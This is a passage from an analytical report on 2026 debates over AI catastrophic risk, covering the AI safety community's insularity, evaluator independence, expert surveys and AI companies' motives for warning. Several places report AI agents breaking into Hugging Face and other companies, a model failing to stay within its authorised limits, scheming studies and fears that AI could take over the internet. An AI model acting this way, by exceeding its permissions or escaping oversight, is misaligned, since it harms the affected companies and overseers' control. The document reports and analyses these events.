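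The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's frame is mixed. OpenAI says the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the company's own measurement is right, ordinary controls can greatly reduce the danger without a breakthrough in alignment. But Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They could reply that giving an agent tools and a network connection counts as deployment. But a laboratory can do that in an afternoon, so the slow stages of adoption they describe would then offer little protection.

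### Which frames fit together

Several of these accounts answer different questions, so a reader can accept them together. A badly chosen goal helps explain what the agents were trying to do, weak security explains how they got out, and poor monitoring explains why nobody stopped them. OpenAI's report draws all three lessons. The ordinary-technology frame is also compatible with concern about injustice. A legal review in Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, so someone can expect AI to spread slowly and still want strict rules for it now. Bender combines concern about injustice with criticism of inflated claims, and *AI 2027* combines the successor and arms-race frames.

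The successor and ordinary-technology frames contradict each other on whether limits outside the machine will hold. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is almost no consistent position between their view and *AI 2027*, and that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong. Still, in 2025 they were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team on where the two groups agree.

Other conflicts are about what to do. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter and Vance both saw a race, but the signatories asked everyone to stop and Vance wanted America to go faster. People who fear attackers want to keep secret the technical details that accident investigators want to publish. Those investigators also need candor from companies, which is harder to get when the same facts could lead to punishment. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders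 in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. American air-crash investigators avoid much of this difficulty because the law gives them access and keeps their findings of cause out of lawsuits.

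## Who makes up the community that warns, and how does that affect what it says?

Many of the warnings about losing control of AI come from a small community of researchers, funders, evaluators and company staff who know each other well. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the Hugging Face attack with two others, is married to Paul Christiano, who warned of an AI takeover in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones, Christiano sat on the board of OpenAI, whose agents Cotra had investigated. Many other people who warn about AI, including Sanders and Bender, have no such connections.

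### Forums, careers, forecasts and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues call this world an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They begin their study with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds web forums where people debate how to do the most good. These discussions lead her to a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time she reads safety research on the same forums.

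Ahmed and her colleagues analysed four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and merge moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so a minister who consults all three may hear only the views of one community.

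The study deliberately describes one community in depth and leaves out others, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that AI safety is only slightly more closed than AI ethics, whose researchers kept to their own field almost as often.

AI safety is now a crowded career path. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Some members of the community have doubts about all this recruiting. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a "pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer reasons that they could double their impact by recruiting two similar people. The post points out that if everyone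 reasoned this way, nobody would do the research.

### Who pays, and who decides who is an expert

Much of the money comes from donors connected to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which according to Transformer has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and her colleagues note that the community carried on without the fund.

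*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) examines how effective altruists decide what to fund. Its section on AI draws on 46 interviews conducted from 2016 to 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and on 15 later ones. Effective altruists usually rank causes by how important and neglected they are, and by whether extra effort would help. They could compare charities that fight malaria or parasitic worms using existing measures of what it costs to save a life. AI safety had no comparable body of evidence or experts, so the funders set out to create one.

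Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, changed his mind about who could judge the danger. In 2011 he shared many of the views of Yudkowsky's institute but declined to recommend a grant to it, partly because few of the people he expected to understand the subject endorsed the institute. By 2016, after Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico open letter, he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the institute's staff. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute $14 million.

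Karnofsky's second test is much easier for insiders to pass than his first. Once a funder decides that outsiders lack the expertise to judge, outsiders' doubts no longer count against a grant. Karnofsky may still have been right, since the AAAI panel had dismissed the danger in 2009 with little argument. But a funder who chooses the experts and then pays them needs some other way to check whether it chose badly. Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, so money intended to make AI safer helped build one of the companies the community now worries about.

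Members raised many of these problems themselves. One told Taillandier and colleagues that everyone in the movement was self-taught and that critics were right to object, though he thought members had largely made up for it. Another hoped that the turn towards the distant future was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". A graduate student said the arguments for AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, and that he was won over by thinking about the welfare of future people. His account is a good example of the fusion that Ahmed describes. The moral argument that persuaded him can show that a disaster would matter enormously, but not that it is likely.

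In UCLA DataX's interview *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropists pay to place journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and she worries that some fellows pass off the community's ideology as news. She also says that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Showing that the money slants the news would require comparing the fellows' articles with their colleagues'. The publication Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, is at least one counterexample, because it published a long attack on the community's insularity.

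### The insularity criticism

Critics call the community insular, citing its lack of outside review, its shared premises and its personal ties. Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, researchers must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers.

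They also have better reasons for skipping peer review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Reviewing in computer science is unpaid and often poor, and some reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. That is understandable, but a two-year forecast is the sort of claim that most needs outside review, and believing it gives people a reason to skip that review.

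Insularity can also affect what researchers study and how they interpret it. Many young researchers have recently taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, called this interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders. Researchers who had studied language software for longer complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering known methods. Another group compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI deceives its overseers, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The group takes the risk seriously but warns that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect rogue AI may read too much into their results.

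Members reply that for years nobody else wanted to do the work. In *Facing AI extinction* (*New Scientist*, 2023), an AI researcher recalls being aware before 2012 of the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assuming that the experts had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. AI had disappointed people so often that most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. Some also had careers to protect. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he worked on AI safety he would lose his funding and could support fewer students.

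This is a strong defence of how the community began. People who took up a neglected question had to train, pay and review one another, and the silence of university experts was weak evidence that there was nothing to worry about. The defence is weaker today because students now want to study AI safety in ordinary computer science departments, where many more people could check the work.

### How independent is METR?

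Personal ties matter most when one part of the community has to judge another. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. In May 2026 it acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", Mother Jones reported.

METR has several safeguards against conflicts of interest. It takes no money from AI companies and says it can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employees appears to be fairly new, because in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated appeal for donations to METR, Barnes said it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any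 conflicts it can't remove. During its 2026 study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, no METR employee owned shares in Anthropic, but one co-author received a job offer from the company and turned it down. METR's updated rules would require a researcher in that position to leave the project.

METR still depends on the companies, which give it free use of their models and can mostly decide whether to let its staff in at all. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence its authors had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*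 (2026). He defended the cuts as a way to avoid showing competitors how to go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by the company and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, for example, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Friendship and free access have not stopped METR from criticising a company's reasoning. It is harder to know what would happen if a finding threatened a major product launch, since the company could choose not to invite METR back.

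Paying evaluators might not solve this. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in established industries. But an evaluator that depends on fees could lose both its access and its income by displeasing a client. A legal right to inspect would protect both paid and unpaid evaluators.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

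Believers sometimes suspect that other AI experts are calm because they have never studied the danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings:

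| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups mostly agree about whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they disagree a lot about whether people could switch it off anyway. Field sorts the experts into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, though many people don't fit neatly into either. Of all participants, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

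Field also asked how well participants knew certain terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot, or had heard only the name. People who knew such terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

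The same numbers would appear if concern came first. People who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who find it silly. Someone who can define "ascendant" and "trine" is more likely than average to believe in astrology, but few would conclude that everyone else is sceptical out of ignorance. On the other hand, people who know the vocabulary of epidemiology may worry more about pandemics because they have learned something true. We can't tell which case AI resembles from a correlation between vocabulary and concern.

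The link is also weaker than Field's conclusion suggests. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Much of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, because a few people who know all the terms and are very worried can produce a correlation of this size in a small sample. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

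Field's experiment tested this more directly. Participants read one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. If sceptics had simply never met the arguments, Russell's passage should have moved them more than the magazine article did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. That counts somewhat against the ignorance explanation, though people can learn little about a field from five minutes of reading. A better test would randomly assign sceptics to a course lasting several weeks and question them again a year later.

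People also choose whether to answer such surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to an earlier and much larger survey by the group AI Impacts. He declined because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent or more. If many sceptics also declined, that figure is too high for the field as a whole.

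### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that confidence in a technology can be highest among people who are committed to it but don't build it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles, called it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the people who know nothing about it to be afraid. The engineers who build a guidance system know which test results are shaky. Officials who are committed to the missile but don't build it see only the published accuracy figure, and are the most confident. Opponents and outsiders are more doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident group in the middle forms a trough.

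Field's survey does not show this pattern clearly. If distance from the neutral rating of 3 is a rough measure of confidence, safety researchers were the most confident about whether the risks are overstated (1.43 points away), followed by industry staff (0.57) and academics (0.27). This is the opposite of what MacKenzie would predict if safety researchers are closest to the question, but industry engineers may be closer, since they build more of the systems. An average near 3 can also result from strong, opposing views that cancel out.

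The reception of METR's study of Anthropic fits the idea better. Researchers from both organisations had seen the redacted evidence, and both were very uncertain what it meant. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had not seen it. He wrote that the acceleration had "obviously" been happening and that time was running out, though he acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong. But people who work inside a company aren't always so uncertain. According to Infobae, some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence.

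MacKenzie's missile officials were too sure that a technology would work as promised, whereas people who warn about AI often fear that it will work too well. The certainty trough could therefore include both a forum reader certain that AI will kill everyone and a salesman certain that his company's model is safe. Both rely on other people's conclusions without seeing how much doubt there was about the evidence.

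## Do AI companies warn out of conviction or self-interest?

Dario Amodei's company sells access to AI models, and he warns that models like these could cause a catastrophe. Some people think the warnings help sales. Others reply that companies rarely advertise a product by saying it might kill its users. In 2026, people inside the industry warned of the danger more often and more bluntly than before, which gave both sides new examples to cite.

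### The warnings of 2026

In a 38-page essay in January, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions might not be ready for it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 people signed that day, all of them employees of companies building frontier models, including Amodei. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

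The AI lab employees who signed the open letter feared that as AI systems did more of the work of building AI, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. In the text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

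On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 115 million views by the next evening.

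*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, summarising a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. But he had come to think that no company could build such systems responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

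Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he thought the risks from current models were low.

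Geoffrey Hinton had set the pattern for this kind of resignation in 2023, when he left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He was already one of the most celebrated scientists in the field, whereas Coxon was a junior researcher almost unknown outside it. Asked about Hubinger's figure of 10 percent, Hinton told the BBC that it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

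Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which he published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face intrusion had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

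He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because studying alignment on the weak models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

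Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

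### Four explanations

One explanation is that the insiders mean what they say, because they work with the models every day and find them frightening. Coxon claimed that executives and researchers hold back in public and are more candid in private, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. If so, their public warnings understate what they believe.

Another possible motive is marketing. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. Amodei's timing encouraged this suspicion, because Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft documents for a public share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted.

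Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Expensive rules burden start-ups most, as Vance argued in Paris, so a large company might welcome them as a way to keep rivals out. Some rules would also hurt particular competitors. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter defending open-weights models, and that Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", in which developers train a model on the output of a better one. He also reports Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated banning open weights. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

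The insiders may also sincerely hold a belief that happens to suit them. Someone at Anthropic can think both that AI is terribly dangerous and that the world will be safer if Anthropic builds it first. The first belief might be a good reason to resign, but the second lets them keep their job, their shares and a sense of purpose. Coxon wrote that his former colleagues understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to do it themselves.

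Different people in the same company may of course have different motives, and one person may have several.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so helps to advertise it. He complained that many critics turn a company's promises into threats. For example, a start-up might boast that its software can read people's emotions from their faces, and a campaigner might warn that governments will use it on everyone. The campaigner wants to stop the product, but neither the campaigner nor the start-up has checked whether it works.

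In 2026 Richard Seymour in *Jacobin* and Philip Ball in *Prospect* used this idea against the warnings about AI. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years. He says it has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it. Journalists then treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they work on the technology, and hardly asked where their ideas came from.

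A frightened researcher and a cynical salesman can both engage in criti-hype by making a product sound more powerful than it is, so the term is useful when nobody can establish the motive. But it applies only if the claims are inflated, which a critic has to show separately. AI agents had broken into several companies by September 2026, so a writer who then said they could do this was describing something that had already happened. It is fairer to apply the term to Amodei's forecast about the entire internet.

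Ball's history is also incomplete. Norbert Wiener argued in 1960 that machines could escape human control, and Nick Bostrom made the same argument in 2014. Neither had an AI company to promote. The industry did amplify the story, and Ball says it drew on a long cultural tradition.

### Sincere but wrong

David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the insiders believe their own warnings and aren't issuing them as marketing, but that this is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He thinks almost the entire AI safety community belongs to the Rationalists, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, which he compares to a cult. He says its members have argued one another into extreme conclusions and are ideologues rather than impartial experts. He adds that their warnings create more hype, whether or not they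 intend this.

The community is insular, but Karpf offers little evidence for such a sweeping description of it. His claim that these people naturally don't want governments to regulate them is weaker. The July letter was a request to the US government, and Coxon quit partly because he thought companies could not manage without government intervention. Karpf could reply that they want governments to adopt whatever the industry's leaders have agreed on. That fits Amodei's second step fairly well, but not Coxon.

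### What each explanation predicts

We can't read Amodei's mind, but the four explanations lead us to expect somewhat different conduct.

| Explanation | What we would expect insiders to do | What would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Give up money or speed because of the danger; worry as much in private as in public | Never paying a price |
| Marketing | Stress the product's power, especially before launches and share sales | Admitting that they have no plan; withholding a finished product |
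| Regulatory capture | Ask for rules that cost rivals more; seek protection from lawsuits and state laws | Supporting rules that mainly bind the largest companies |
| Convenient sincerity | Accept costs until they threaten the company's lead, then find a reason to continue | Stopping alone while a rival carries on |

A company that sincerely fears its own product may still keep building it. The usual explanation is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two laboratories each value a joint slowdown at 3 and an all-out race at 1. If only one of them races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gets a laboratory 4 instead of 3 if its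 rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down together.

Given these invented numbers, a worried company will keep building and ask someone else to enforce a slowdown, as Amodei does. State legislators who wrote frontier AI laws gave similar advice in a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), saying that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

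But the example depends on valuing a win at 4. A company that expected the winner's machine to kill everyone would not value winning so highly, and might do best to slow down even if its rival didn't. To justify racing, a company's leaders have to believe the technology is much safer in their own hands than in anyone else's. This belief may be right, but it is the one we should examine most carefully, because it is so convenient for the people who hold it.

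### What the insiders gave up

Coxon gave up money to accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of recklessness. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Other researchers who had resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably owned their shares by then. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, and Karpf expected him to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Even so, giving up the Anthropic shares is strong evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence about the people who stayed, and Coxon himself said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors.

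The anonymous signatures on the July letter are also weak evidence against self-promotion as a motive, since signing anonymously doesn't build a public reputation.

OpenAI accepted delays in training and releasing its models. Altman said the Hugging Face intrusion was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause its own model training. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported another pause in September after more trouble with agents. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

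Two weeks is a long time for a company competing to build better AI, and a company that wanted only to advertise its models' power would have little reason to withhold one. But OpenAI could have paused without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Its software had just broken into another business, and most companies' lawyers would recommend a halt after that. A model that ignores its limits is also a defective product. The pauses show that OpenAI's leaders took the near-term danger seriously, but they don't reveal much about what those leaders expect from superintelligence.

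Anthropic gave up some secrecy by admitting evaluators, and by November it was working with them. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that the labs are not granting the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In thezvi's judgement, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

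### What they kept

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, a month after Amodei's 38-page warning, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer.

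Defenders can argue that Anthropic faces a prisoner's dilemma, since if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and the world might be no safer. But Anthropic must have known about competitors when it promised to pause, and such a promise matters only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its position. Anthropic withdrew the promise as competition intensified. This is roughly what we would expect from convenient sincerity, but we would also expect it if Anthropic's leaders had honestly changed their minds about whether pausing alone does any good.

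Amodei's later essays also leave it unclear whether he warns out of conviction or self-interest. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. TheZvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. Without a stated test, nobody outside the company can tell whether that condition has been met.

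### What they asked lawmakers for

Anthropic's lobbying gives the capture theory mixed support. The company backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to The Decoder, Amodei now also wants mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator inspects aircraft before they fly. A start-up would find such inspections harder to afford than Anthropic would. Amodei replies that the laws he supports, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, exempt smaller companies. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the burden.

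TheZvi quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law, and that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted to write its own rules would probably ask for the opposite, one weak national law and protection in court. However, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that federal law should override state law on the specific safety functions it covers.

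The industry has also not lobbied as a bloc. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. If they had warned of extinction to get laws that shut out small rivals, they passed up a good opportunity. Perhaps they wanted weaker rules that were easier to follow, but that is a different strategy from frightening legislators into passing strict ones.

Political spending would not settle the question either, because a company that feared a catastrophe and one that wanted to burden its rivals might well fund the same candidates.

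### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors pushed them 17 percent above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Two months of headlines about extinction had not frightened buyers away. The marketing theory predicts this, but a sincere warning might have had the same effect on investors who cared only about the models' power.

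The share price is also almost no evidence of whether investors believed the warnings. Even an investor who accepted Hubinger's 10 percent could sensibly buy, because the shares may make them rich if AI turns out to be safe, and keeping their money in the bank would gain them nothing if it kills everyone.

On 30 November, 11 days after the shares went on sale, Amodei asked for a federal power to halt AI development temporarily. If he had warned people only to sell the offering, he could have stopped by then, although founders usually keep large holdings after a listing and would still benefit from a high price. The listing probably matters more for Anthropic's future decisions. Slowing down could now disappoint public shareholders, so the company's next costly decision will be a better test of its convictions than those it made as a private company.

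The record is hard to explain as pure marketing, and only some of it fits regulatory capture. Several individuals were plainly sincere. The best explanation for the companies' behavior, especially Anthropic's, is that they sincerely believe their warnings but put competing for the lead first when the two conflict.

### Why the motive does not settle the question

AI companies' motives for warning about AI don't show whether it is dangerous. A warning that serves a company's interests may still be true. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) argues that the bosses of AI companies may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill us all anyway. Sincerity doesn't prove the danger either, since people have sincerely predicted the end of the world many times.

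A person's motive matters when we have to take their word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn you 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent if it weren't. Her warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise your estimate to about 47 percent. A seller who profits from alarm might warn you 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent if it weren't, so his warning should raise your estimate only to about 14 percent.

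The numbers are made up, but they show how much suspicion can justify. Distrusting the seller is a reason to stay close to the estimate you had before he spoke, but not to go below it, as people do when they conclude from Anthropic's listing that the danger must be invented.

The same skepticism applies to people who offer reassurance. The Tribune's *TechTonic* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said there was "a 0 per cent chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so it would presumably lose a lot of business in a slowdown.

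If Karpf is even partly right, many of the 1,324 signatories belong to the community that Ahmed and her colleagues studied, so together they represent far fewer than 1,324 independent opinions.

How much weight a warning deserves also depends on what the person is claiming. When outsiders can check the evidence, as METR's investigators did with the Hugging Face transcripts, the company's motives matter much less. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence deserves considerable weight even without such a check, because it embarrasses his employer and concerns work he leads. His 10 percent forecast is about the whole world, and running an alignment team gives him much less authority on that.

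## What does the public make of the warnings, and does the messenger matter?

Most people hear about warnings like Amodei's from journalists, who decide which dangers to report and whom to quote. Researchers have measured those choices. In the autumn of 2026, five pollsters asked Americans how worried they were about AI and what they wanted done.

### Which dangers reach the news

Eric Horvitz, who commissioned the sceptical AAAI panel in 2008, later helped to measure press coverage of such fears. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to label each paragraph for its mood and for particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two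 or three to one. The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control more than tripled after the 1980s, but it rose from almost nothing, and the labellers marked this fear only 231 times in thirty years.

Some of the 231 are probably mistakes, because a single labeller's vote was enough to include each one. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They also noticed that coverage rose sharply in late 2009, after a front-page story about Horvitz's own panel. That story was apparently the 2009 *Times* article that called the scientists "impressed and alarmed", a description that fits the panel's report poorly.

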